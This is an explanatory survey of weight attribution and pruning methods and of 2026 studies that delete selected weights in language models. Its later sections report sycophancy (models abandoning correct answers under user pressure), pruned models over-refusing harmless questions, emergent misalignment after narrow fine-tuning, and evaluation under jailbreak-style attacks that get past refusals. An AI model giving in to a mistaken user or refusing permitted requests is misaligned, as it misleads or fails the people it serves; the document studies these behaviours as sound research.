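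Even brute-force testing gives the wrong answer here if it changes one weight at a time. Second-order terms don't help, because all the derivatives are zero at the starting point. Averaging the gradient along a path helps if both weights shrink together. Each slope is then 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, which gives each weight an effect of −0.5 and the correct total of −1. But this requires choosing the pair in advance.

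Large networks contain such backups too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the name. The model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference between two logits, is originally 2.57. Removing the three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

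Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-deletion effect as a useless component, so no score built from these quantities can tell the two apart. Their alternative, CoAx, measures the effect of deleting each head in the intact model and again with the three main heads removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows.

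The next table compares how well several scores pick out the eight known backups among 141 heads. A value of 1 means every backup ranks above every non-backup head, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give.

| Score | State of the model | Ability to find backups |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching, blocking one layer's gradient at a time | Intact | 0.665 |
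| Gradient score | Main heads removed | 0.767 |
| Growth in a gradient estimate | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in deletion effect (CoAx) | Both | 0.941 |

The gradient estimate does almost as well as real deletion when it uses both states, so the problem is mainly where researchers measure the gradient. But the method requires knowing which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score for finding the backups fell to 0.40.

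A general formula covers both the overcounting and the backups. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of patching a set of components together equals the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. For the 26 heads in the full version of this GPT-2 circuit, that is about 67 million terms. These terms can make a larger intervention less harmful than a smaller one. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their values on another prompt lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, less than replacing only the circuit's 26 heads did.

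### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Optimal Brain Damage uses only the curvature along each weight separately. Optimal Brain Surgeon, by Hassibi and Stork, uses the full matrix of second derivatives, H, including the entries that link pairs of weights. It also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted one.

Suppose an output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 and x2 are two activations that rise and fall together. The average of x1², and of x2², is 1, and the average of x1·x2 is 0.9. Both weights are 1, and the squared error is at its minimum of 0. Changing the weights by δ₁ and δ₂ then raises the loss by

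δ₁² + δ₂² + 1.8·δ₁δ₂

| Change | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Delete w1, keep w2 at 1 | 1 |
| Delete w1, raise w2 to 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Delete w1 and w2 | 3.8 |
| Delete w1 and w2, if w2 had been −1 | 0.2 |

Optimal Brain Damage gives the first number. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives the second because x2 can do most of the work of x1 if its weight is larger. In general, the method finds the changes δ that raise the loss least while setting weight q to zero. The solution for the rise in loss is

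L_q = θ_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H and [H⁻¹]_qq is its diagonal entry for weight q. The accompanying changes to all the weights are

δ = −(θ_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · (column q of H⁻¹)

If H is diagonal, both formulas reduce to Optimal Brain Damage. Hassibi and Stork report that H was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they examined.

Hassibi and Stork tested three ways of choosing a weight to delete from a nine-weight network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. From one trained starting point, ranking by size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight. Retraining couldn't restore the function after deleting the weight chosen by size or by Optimal Brain Damage. The network had zero error, without retraining, after deleting the weight chosen by Optimal Brain Surgeon. Across several starting points, only Optimal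 Brain Surgeon chose correctly every time.

Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced networks for three small logic benchmarks from 58 weights to 14, 39 to 15 and 39 to 4 with no loss of accuracy. With some retraining, it also cut a network for pronouncing English text from 5,546 weights to 1,560 and lowered its test error.

The drawback is that H is large. Hassibi and Stork build it from products of the output's gradients, so they need no true second derivatives, but it still has n² entries for n weights. At four bytes per entry, H takes up 4 terabytes for a million weights and 4 million terabytes for a billion. Computing its inverse takes on the order of P·n² operations for P training examples, and the procedure computes it again each time it deletes a weight and updates the others.

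This careful treatment of the surviving weights still leaves out part of the problem. The last two rows of the table show that the damage from deleting w1 depends on whether w2 goes too, and in which direction w2 pushes the output. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, point out that choosing one weight at a time ignores this dependence. They look instead for a set of weights whose effects cancel, by minimising

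½ Σᵢ Σⱼ θᵢhᵢⱼθⱼ

over all pairs i and j in the set. Finding the best set exactly is hopeless for a network of any reasonable size, since there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 weights out of 100. Their program starts from a randomised version of pruning by size and swaps weights in and out of the set as long as the estimated loss falls by more than a small threshold. The selection outperformed other methods when very few weights remained.

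### Pruning in 140 steps

Taking smaller steps avoids storing H. When several weights change by small amounts δⱼ, the gradient of weight i changes by about

Σⱼ hᵢⱼδⱼ

so a second backward pass automatically includes the interactions with everything that has already changed. In the three-weight network, the gradient of w2 is 1. Deleting w1 changes it by 2 · (−0.5) = −1, to 0. The recomputed deletion score of w2 is therefore 0, and the total prediction for deleting one weight and then the other is −3 + 0 = −3, which is correct.

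Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, tested how much this helps. They compared four ways of scoring a weight θ with loss gradient g and approximate curvature G:

- weight size, θ²
- Optimal Brain Damage, ½Gθ²
- a linear model of the loss, the absolute value of gθ
- a quadratic model, the absolute value of −gθ + ½Gθ²

None of the four includes interactions between weights. The linear model is the weight-times-gradient score, computed from the average gradient of the loss.

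The researchers trained three networks, then deleted 98.85% of the 260,000 weights in a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 95.6% of the weights in two classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR10), VGG11 and a version of ResNet-18. They deleted the weights either in one step or in up to 140 steps, recomputing the scores before each one, and then retrained the network once. In some runs they added a penalty on large weights to the scores to keep each step short. Every result is an average over five random starting points.

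Pruning in more steps greatly reduced the damage from all three gradient-based methods. When Optimal Brain Damage pruned in one step without the size penalty, the loss diverged in all five runs. The table shows the change in training loss right after pruning in 140 steps, at the best penalty for each method (smaller is better).

| Network | Weight size | Optimal Brain Damage | Linear | Quadratic |
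|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11, CIFAR10 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

The linear and quadratic models perform almost equally well. The quadratic model's lead exceeds the statistical uncertainty only on MNIST, and the model needs extra computation for the curvature. Optimal Brain Damage does worse than both on two of the networks, probably because it assumes that the gradient is zero. The gradient may be close to zero after training, but not after the first deletions. As it moves away from zero during pruning, the linear score becomes more informative.

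How the deletions are divided among the steps also matters. If every step deletes the same number of weights, the last steps delete a large share of the few that remain. Laurent and colleagues needed roughly ten times as many equal steps to match a schedule in which each step deletes fewer weights than the one before. If every step instead deletes the same fraction of the remaining weights, each of 140 steps deletes about 2.2%. For VGG11, with 9.7 million weights, the first step would still delete more than 200,000.

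Preserving the loss mattered much less once the networks were retrained. The next table shows the rise in validation error, in percentage points, before and after retraining. Each number is the best across settings, and the best settings before retraining differed from those after it.

| Network | Weight size | Optimal Brain Damage | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 72.1 → 2.4 | 64.9 → 2.0 | 16.4 → 1.9 | 15.2 → 1.9 |
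| VGG11, CIFAR10 | 56.2 → 0.2 | 18.8 → −0.1 | 5.9 → −0.3 | 5.9 → −0.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 74.1 → 0.2 | 49.1 → 0.2 | 26.8 → 0.1 | 21.5 → 0.2 |

Before retraining, the linear score beat weight size by about 50 points on every network. Afterwards, its lead was half a point on two networks and negligible on the third. On the CIFAR10 networks, one pass through the training data erased the difference in training loss. Across all runs, the rank correlation between the loss change from pruning and the error after retraining was 0.67 on MNIST, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for ResNet-18. Other retraining learning rates didn't raise these correlations.

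The choice of which weights to delete still matters somewhat, because random deletion left the MNIST network with a 47% error after retraining and the CIFAR10 networks at chance. But someone who plans to retrain gains little from predicting the damage more accurately. Someone who wants to know which weights a trained network relies on doesn't retrain it, so the results before retraining are the relevant ones.

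### No settled threshold for trusting the sum

In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) looked for how large an interaction can get before the additive prediction becomes unreliable. He used small transformers that he trained to look up a value by its key. A marker in the input indicates whether the key is plain or encoded, so the network has to decode only some keys.

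In each of five trained networks, Khemais found a few attention heads and feed-forward blocks that carry this distinction, and removed a few directions from their weight matrices. He did this for every combination of these components, 39 in all. For each combination, he predicted the output by assuming that the remaining components keep their original outputs, and compared this prediction with the actual output of the edited network. The interaction is the largest gap between the two, in logits.

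In the first 14 combinations, the additive prediction worked whenever the interaction was below 6.78 and failed whenever it was above 9.95, and no combination fell in between. Khemais then applied this rule, unchanged, to all 39 combinations on new inputs. Nine violated it, and seven fell in the gap that had been empty. The prediction succeeded with interactions as large as 10.41 and failed with some as small as 4.49. Larger interactions still tended to go with worse predictions, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between the size of the interaction and how often the predicted answer was right. A different task and a smaller network gave −0.90 over 15 combinations. So a larger interaction makes the additive prediction less trustworthy, but no known cutoff carries over to new cases.

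Interactions can also change the kind of failure, so testing one edit alone may not predict how a larger edit will fail. In one network, editing a single attention head made the model decode keys that were already plain, and it gave the corresponding wrong answer on 93% of those inputs. Editing the same head together with the feed-forward block in its layer left the model reading plain keys correctly but treating coded keys as plain, and it gave the corresponding wrong answer on 97.7% of the coded inputs.

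These edits involve a few components within one layer or several. In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais derives an exact expression for the interaction between two layers. If each edit is applied gradually, with t₁ and t₂ running from 0 (no edit) to 1 (full edit), the interaction is the mixed second derivative of the output with respect to t₁ and t₂, averaged over all combinations of the two. The three-weight network gives a quick check. With w1 and w2 reduced by the fractions t₁ and t₂,

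f = 3(1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) − 2

The mixed derivative is 3 everywhere, so the interaction is 3, as before. In a large network the derivative varies as the weights change, and Khemais doesn't find a usable upper limit for it. He derives a limit for a single attention layer, but the version that uses only the weights is typically about 170,000 times too large.

The interactions aren't negligible in practice. In 18 of the 39 combinations, the edited components were in different layers. The typical interaction was 0.59 logits between layers and 0.31 within layers, but the typical total was 0.30 because the two kinds often cancel. Correcting for one kind alone could therefore make a prediction worse. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model, Khemais deleted a head and a feed-forward block from different layers on three name-completion prompts. The interactions were 7%, 12% and 33% of the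 sum of the two separate effects. He found no rule that predicted their sign, but three cases are too few to exclude one.

All of these tests remove parts of whole heads and blocks, which is a much larger change than deleting a few scattered weights. Interactions between individual weights could be weaker on average, but there are many more of them.

### Directions that go out of date

The same problem arises when the goal is to change a function rather than preserve it. Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt (2026), in *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity*, score one weight's sensitivity by the norm of its Jacobian column, averaged over inputs and outputs. To change all the weights together so that the function moves in a chosen way, they solve for the combination of columns that best matches the desired change in the outputs.

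Their test network learned to separate an inner disc from the ring around it. A perfect solution looks the same after any rotation, but a network trained on only a quarter of the picture learns an imperfect one. The researchers computed one direction in weight space that should rotate the learned function and another that should make it more symmetric. They then moved the weights along each direction in two ways, either keeping the original direction throughout or recomputing the Jacobian and the direction at every step.

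The recomputed directions had the predicted effect. The fixed ones could drift far from the intended change in a trained network, although the two versions behaved similarly in an untrained one. The same happened in networks that had learned the motion of a particle in a rotationally symmetric force field, where fixed directions worked for the first few steps before errors built up. These networks are small and the comparison is mostly visual, but the familiar explanation applies. Each column of the Jacobian depends on the other weights, so the old columns no longer describe the current network once those weights have moved.

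A score for choosing which weights to train can drift in the same way. It describes the first steps of fine-tuning, and the ranking may change once the weights have moved far.

### Change a little, re-score and repeat

The practical repair is to make a small change, compute the scores again and continue. In the three-weight network, w1 and w2 can shrink to zero together in K equal steps, with new gradients at each step. The predicted total change is −3(K + 1)/K:

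| Steps | Predicted change in f | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −3 |
| 2 | −4.5 | −3 |
| 10 | −3.3 | −3 |
| 100 | −3.03 | −3 |

Each tenfold increase in steps makes the error ten times smaller. Real deletion sets whole weights to zero instead of shrinking them, so a small step means deleting only a few weights at a time.

Re-scoring can also reveal a backup weight once the weights it backs up have been deleted. In the network min(1, u1 + u2) with u1 = u2 = 0.9, both gradients are 0. Deleting u1 leaves a sum of 0.9, and the gradient of u2 rises from 0 to 1, so its new score keeps it from being deleted. But if a single step deletes every weight with a score of 0, it removes both, and the output falls to 0. Deleting fewer weights per step makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

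Scoring takes little computation compared with training. Laurent and colleagues used 1,000 examples per round, which worked as well as the whole training set, while fewer examples gave worse results. For VGG11, 140 rounds therefore process 140,000 examples, about 1% of the number processed in training. For the billion-weight model that takes 10 milliseconds per run, one round on 1,000 inputs takes about 30 seconds, and 140 rounds take 70 minutes. If that model were re-scored after every single deletion, deleting half the weights would take about 475 years.

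Retraining between rounds usually takes the larger share of the compute. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *OrthoReg*, note that deleting 2% of a network's filters per round takes 42 rounds to remove 84%, and the network is retrained after each one. They also measured the problem that such small steps are meant to avoid. In VGG-13, an image classifier, they deleted random groups of filters and compared the squared change in loss with the sum of the filters' separate scores. As the groups grew from 10% to 40% of the filters, the correlation fell to nearly zero.

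Part of that failure comes from the arithmetic rather than the network. Each filter's score is the square of its estimated effect, so adding the scores leaves out any cancellation between filters, just as squaring each weight's effect separately leaves it out within one filter.

Lubana and colleagues respond by training the network with a penalty that makes the filters in a layer as different from each other as possible. With this penalty the correlation stayed high, and they removed 84% of a ResNet-34's filters in three rounds without losing accuracy. Their derivation doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the cross term they want to eliminate is the product of two filters' unsquared estimated effects, which can be nonzero even when the filters differ. The penalty also requires further training before pruning, so it doesn't help in studying a network as it is.

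Re-scoring never brings back a weight that an earlier round deleted by mistake, which is one reason the Combinatorial Brain Surgeon uses swaps. Mistakes are at least easy to detect, because measuring the joint effect of deleting a whole set takes one forward pass per input, the same as for one weight. The hard part is searching among the possible sets. After each round, subtracting the sum of the signed scores from the measured change gives the total interaction for that step. If the difference is large, the remedy is to undo the step and delete fewer weights, which takes more rounds.

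## What selected weights show about language models

Interpretability researchers delete weights from a language model to look for a specific kind of damage, which engineers would try to avoid when pruning a network. If the model loses one behaviour but keeps its other abilities, that behaviour depended on something those weights did. Several studies from 2026 use gradient scores to find such weights, but it is much harder to tell whether the model stores the behaviour in them.

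### Scoring a behaviour against a control

Scoring weights on examples of one behaviour isn't enough, because many of the top weights will be ones that the model needs for any text at all. This is probably part of the reason why deleting weights by Weight-Adjusted Gradient left some models repeating a single word. The usual design therefore compares two rankings:

1. Collect examples of the behaviour and score every weight on them.
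2. Score every weight again on control data, such as ordinary questions and instructions.
3. Select the weights that rank high on the behaviour but not on the control data.
4. Set them to zero, then test the behaviour on new examples and run general tests of ability.

With made-up scores for four weights, the selection works like this:

| Weight | Score on the behaviour | Score on control data | Decision |
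|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | Leave, because the model needs it for everything |
| B | 7 | 0.1 | Delete |
| C | 0.2 | 9 | Leave |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | Leave |

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, call their version of this design B-TAP. As in SNIP, the score is the weight times the gradient of the loss, here computed on a given response. For the behaviour they keep the sign, because they want only weights whose deletion should make the response less likely. For the control data they use the absolute value, since a weight with a strong effect in either direction is worth protecting. They use the scores only to choose candidate weights, then test whether those weights matter by deleting them and measuring the effect.

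Behaviour could change after deletion simply because of the size or location of the selected weights. Weight times gradient favours large weights, and deleting a large weight is a bigger change than deleting a small one. The selected weights may also cluster in a few sensitive layers. A fair comparison therefore requires deleting the same number of other weights of similar size from the same matrices. Orgad and colleagues sort the selected weights of each matrix into 20 groups by size, then replace each group with the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size.

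In Orgad and colleagues' models, deleting random weights that matched the selected ones in number, location and size changed almost nothing, either in the behaviour or in general ability. This rules out those properties as explanations for the effect of deleting the selected weights. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because deleting nearly any random set of this size has no effect in a model with billions of weights, as they point out.

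Two of their other controls are more demanding. When they kept the selected weights and deleted the next ones in the ranking, the behaviour weakened less, and in one model the deletion damaged instruction following more. They also tried the procedure on factual recall, using trivia questions. Factual accuracy fell only when an unrelated ability also declined, so the procedure can't remove every behaviour without damaging other abilities.

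### Harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues studied which weights matter for answering harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion weights. They scored the weights on 412 harmful requests with answers and on 412 ordinary instructions, then deleted 5 to 10 of every million weights. In the Llama model, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

A classifier rated answers to new requests under eight kinds of attack that get past a model's refusals, on a scale from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1 (a specific, compliant answer). Deleting the selected weights sharply reduced the ratings, by 32% to more than 99% across five of the attacks, depending on the attack and the model. When a pruned model couldn't refuse, it often produced repetitive or incoherent text.

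The pruned models' performance on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and code stayed close to normal. Instruction following dropped the most, partly because the models became too cautious and refused more often, including on harmless questions about financial advice.

Deleting weights that Orgad and colleagues selected using only requests about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though they had excluded malware requests that also fitted those categories. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was harmful. Refusing and answering depend on largely separate sets of weights, and impairing one ability leaves the other mostly intact. Further training on a small set of harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the deletion had kept the models from using the knowledge without erasing it.

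The separation between harmful answers and general ability was clearer in models after safety training than before it. In checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, a separation that went beyond refusals appeared only once training began to use pairs of better and worse answers. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training in general.

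They also applied the design to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as poor medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned a copy of a model, scored weights on the copy's answers, and deleted the highest-scoring weights from the original before fine-tuning it in the same way. The original still learned the narrow behaviour, but it misbehaved less on unrelated topics. Deleting random weights or the weights behind harmful answers did not have this effect.

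The behaviour needs these weights, but they don't produce it alone, since deleting all the others destroys the model.

### Sycophancy

Factual sycophancy is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used B-TAP to find 1,000 weights that support it in each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, or about one weight in ten million. They scored the weights on 512 questions where the model had given in to the user, with neutral questions and ordinary instructions as control data. Because raw scores can have different scales in different matrices, they converted each score to a rank within its matrix before comparing weights across the model.

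The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer on new questions, in percent.

| Model and form of pressure | Intact | Selected weights deleted | Matched random weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wording used for scoring | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 |
| Llama, user pushes back after the answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| Llama, user gives an argument | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 |
| Qwen, wording used for scoring | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.8 |
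| Qwen, user pushes back after the answer | 38.1 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen, user gives an argument | 72.1 | 45.5 | 72.6 |

The effect carried over to forms of pressure not used to select the weights. General ability held up, with a few exceptions. Deleting the selected weights lowered Qwen's score by 3.6 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and by 3.7 on a coding test, while deleting random weights barely changed either score.

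Shapira and colleagues then tested what else the same 1,000 weights do. They gave each model questions it had answered wrongly, along with the correct answer from a source described as reliable. They measured how far the source moved the model towards that answer in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the answer's probability. Deleting the weights cut this movement from 6.14 to 2.86 in Llama and from 24.86 to 18.72 in Qwen, so both models also became worse at accepting good corrections. In Llama, the corrections lost 53% of their influence, while a user's wrong suggestions lost only 35%. The balance was better in Qwen, where corrections lost 25% and wrong suggestions lost 42%.

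They also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources and no user opinions. In Llama, 39% of the resulting weights matched the original 1,000, and in Qwen 30% did. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, 85% matched in Llama and 70% in Qwen. When they selected weights for trivia recall, about 1% matched.

These weights seem to help the model revise its answers in response to what it reads, and giving in to a mistaken user is one case of that. Deleting them had no consistent effect on other behaviour that people call sycophantic, such as praising a user's poor work. Someone who had run only the first experiment might have called them "the sycophancy weights", so the label on a set of weights depends on which other behaviours the researchers test.

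### Memorised text

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues looked for the weights that let Pythia models recite their training data (*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, 2026). They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They studied 64 memorised passages and 64 control passages that the models had seen in training but couldn't recite.

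The score estimates how much a weight helped the model learn a passage, much as Synaptic Intelligence does for a whole task. At each saved checkpoint, Eichin and colleagues multiplied the slope of the loss on the passage by the change that one training step on the passage would make to the weight, and they added up these products across checkpoints.

In Pythia-1B, deleting the top 200 weights per million removed nearly all recitation, even when the scores came from only the first 2,000 training steps. With scores from later in training, deleting the top 20 per million was enough. The loss on the control passages rose by less than 0.1 after the smaller deletions, but the largest ones broke the model. In models of up to a billion weights, deleting a single attention head also removed the recitation.

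The method failed at first because the highest-scoring weights were mostly in the embedding matrix, which turns each input token into activations. Deleting them damaged the control text as quickly as the memorised text. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the high scores reflected how much training moves the embeddings, so they left that matrix out. They might have filtered out these weights automatically by also scoring the control passages and protecting the weights that scored highest on them, as B-TAP does.

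This study's evidence is weaker than that of the other two. The study used the same passages to score weights and to test deletions, so it doesn't show whether other memorised text would disappear too. The main results don't include a comparison with random deletion, and Eichin and colleagues say the effects on other predictions remain unclear.

### Languages and brain recordings

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared deletions in language models with human brain recordings. They fine-tuned six models from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with about 7 to 14 billion weights each, separately on English, Chinese and French novels. They scored every weight by its size times the sum of its absolute gradients during fine-tuning.

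Weights were ranked for a shared "core" by the sum of their scores for the three languages. They were ranked for each language by their relative rank in that language minus the higher of their ranks in the other two. The top 1% of each ranking was then deleted, about 100,000 times the share that Shapira and colleagues deleted.

The brain recordings came from 112 people who listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their native language inside an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. For each small volume of brain tissue, Cui and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the signal from the model's final-layer activations. Deleting the core weights cut the correlation between predicted and recorded signals by 60% on average across the brain.

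But the deletion also severely damaged the models' ability to predict text. Perplexity in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than the 150,000 or so that the model would get by guessing uniformly among its tokens. The result may simply mean that a broken language model is bad at predicting brain activity. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing deletions that do equal damage to the model's language ability.

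The paper reports that deleting random weights hurt much less, but it doesn't describe matching them to the selected weights by size. Since the score includes weight size, the selected weights were probably much larger than the random ones. The top 1% by this score would also likely include any super weights, and deleting just one of those can ruin a model.

The language-specific deletions are more informative because the models kept working. Deleting English-specific weights weakened the predictions most for English listeners, and the same pattern held for Chinese and French. Deleting English or French weights weakened predictions for listeners of the other language more than for Chinese listeners. The three deletions act as controls for one another because they remove the same number of weights, chosen in the same way, and differ only in the language. The effects were smaller than those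 of deleting the core, and the study used one story in three languages.

### Changing a behaviour and locating it

Such experiments don't show that the model stores a behaviour in the weights that change it when edited. For example, changing any one weight in the three-weight network can raise its output from 1 to 4, but none of these edits shows that the original output was located in the edited weight.

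In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the inference on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Earlier researchers had located facts with causal tracing, in which a researcher gives the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" but adds random noise to the representation of "Paris", so the model can no longer answer "France". The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability recovers. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

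Hase and colleagues tested whether edits to a fact work best in the layers where tracing suggests the model stores it. They used ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in a chosen layer to replace a fact with a false one. They edited 652 facts at several layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result at that layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where users of ROME normally edit GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

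One reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer they tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. That supports their point, because a successful edit in a particular layer is then weak evidence that the fact was stored there. Tracing predicted success better when they changed the editing task to resemble tracing, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

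*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests tracing of activations in whole layers, so it provides little evidence about how accurate gradient scores for weights are. Its criticism of inferring a location from a successful intervention applies whichever method is used to choose the weights. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extends this criticism with an example in which the best edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as training the whole model.

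The same problem affects unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. Many unlearning methods change only a chosen region of the weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this idea in controlled experiments and found no fixed set of weights that a method must change to unlearn successfully. They conclude that confining changes to a region does not by itself show that the knowledge is gone.

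Deletion experiments avoid part of this criticism, since a behaviour that fails without certain weights did depend on them. But a behaviour can depend on a weight without being stored in it. In the three-weight network, the route through w1 and w2 needs both weights, and neither holds the route's contribution alone. The harmful answers that came back after a little training are a similar case in a real model.

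### Knowledge planted in known weights

To test a localisation method, researchers need to know which weights hold the knowledge. Comparing its results with another method's only measures whether the two agree. One solution is to put the knowledge into weights the researchers choose.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested five localisation methods by training only a small set of neurons on a passage until the model memorised it, then checking whether the methods could find those neurons. In a second benchmark, they deleted the neurons each method picked and measured how much of an already memorised passage the model forgot. According to a summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), localisation can pinpoint neurons that contribute to memorisation, but removing them often damages the memory of other passages as well.

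In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge in individual weights. They took 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights in two OLMo models, which have 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Training text about one of these people could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while other text could change any weight.

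They then used three unlearning methods to remove the people in three of the groups and keep the rest. Their main measure is the chance that a random weight from the target groups shows more sign of having been changed than a random weight from elsewhere. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method reached 0.515, where guessing gives 0.5. One of the three, MemFlex, uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change, and it did no better.

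The best method still almost completely stopped the model from producing the addresses, so its good test results did not show whether it had changed the right weights. Boglioni and colleagues then attacked the models by training them further on other personal data and repeatedly prompting them for the removed addresses. Many addresses returned after MemFlex and another method, and some returned after the best one. The fewest returned after an "oracle", a simple gradient-based method that could change only the weights known to hold the target groups. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best ordinary method held up as well as the oracle.

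The experiment evaluates the changes that unlearning methods make. The testbed could also evaluate a sensitivity score, by ranking weights by weight times gradient on the planted facts and checking how many of the top-ranked weights belong to the right group.

Planted knowledge may also differ from what a model learns in normal training. Boglioni and colleagues forced each group's details into a scattered 5% of the weights, and they acknowledge that an ordinary model may not store its memories so locally. Even in their models, producing an address requires the rest of the network. The masks show which weights training used to store the information, but a method could block the answer without changing those weights by deleting others needed to retrieve it.

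### Replies to the critics

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the fault lies in current localisation methods, and that a better one could still guide editing. Causal tracing and attribution patching identify components that strongly affect the output. When a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, some layers look up the sport from the name, and later components extract it to produce the answer. Interfering with the extraction stops the usual answer but leaves the fact in the activations, where a different prompt might still retrieve it.

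Guo and colleagues therefore looked for the lookup layers, using simple classifiers to predict the correct sport from each layer's activations. Edits to the lookup layers were more robust than edits guided by output tracing. This agrees with the oracle result in LACUNA, where a crude method did well because it was given the right weights to change. Both results are consistent with Hase and colleagues, who showed that one can overwrite a fact almost anywhere. Guo and colleagues were trying to remove a fact so that nobody could recover it, which is a stricter test of whether an edit reached the right place.

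Orgad and colleagues make a narrower claim that avoids the dispute about storage. By deleting weights, they show that harmful answers depend on a small set that most of the other abilities they tested don't need. They acknowledge that these weights are not the whole mechanism.

### Single weights or components

All the studies that score single weights share an assumption that a single weight is a sensible unit. Consider a layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights, which one can write as the sum of two simpler matrices:

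```
3  1       2  2        1  -1
1  3   =   2  2   +   -1   1
```

For the input (1, 1), the layer outputs (4, 4). The first piece produces all of this and the second produces (0, 0), so deleting the second piece changes nothing on this input. Deleting any one of the four weights, however, changes one of the outputs from 4 to either 3 or 1. For the input (1, −1), the second piece produces the whole output and the first produces (0, 0). A ranking of single weights would show that every weight matters on both inputs, but not that the layer does two separate jobs.

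Parameter decomposition looks for pieces like these in trained networks. Bushnaq and colleagues split every weight matrix into pieces, each the outer product of two lists of numbers. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be needed on any given input. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the output unchanged.

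The 2025 version of the method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, replaced gradient estimates of each piece's importance with a trained predictor. One reason for the redesign was that the gradient estimates were inaccurate. Another was that each piece in the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, was as large as the whole network, while an outer product can be stored as two short lists of numbers. Gradients are also poorly suited to checking that any combination of pieces can be removed, because two redundant weights can both have a gradient of zero even when removing both would change the output.

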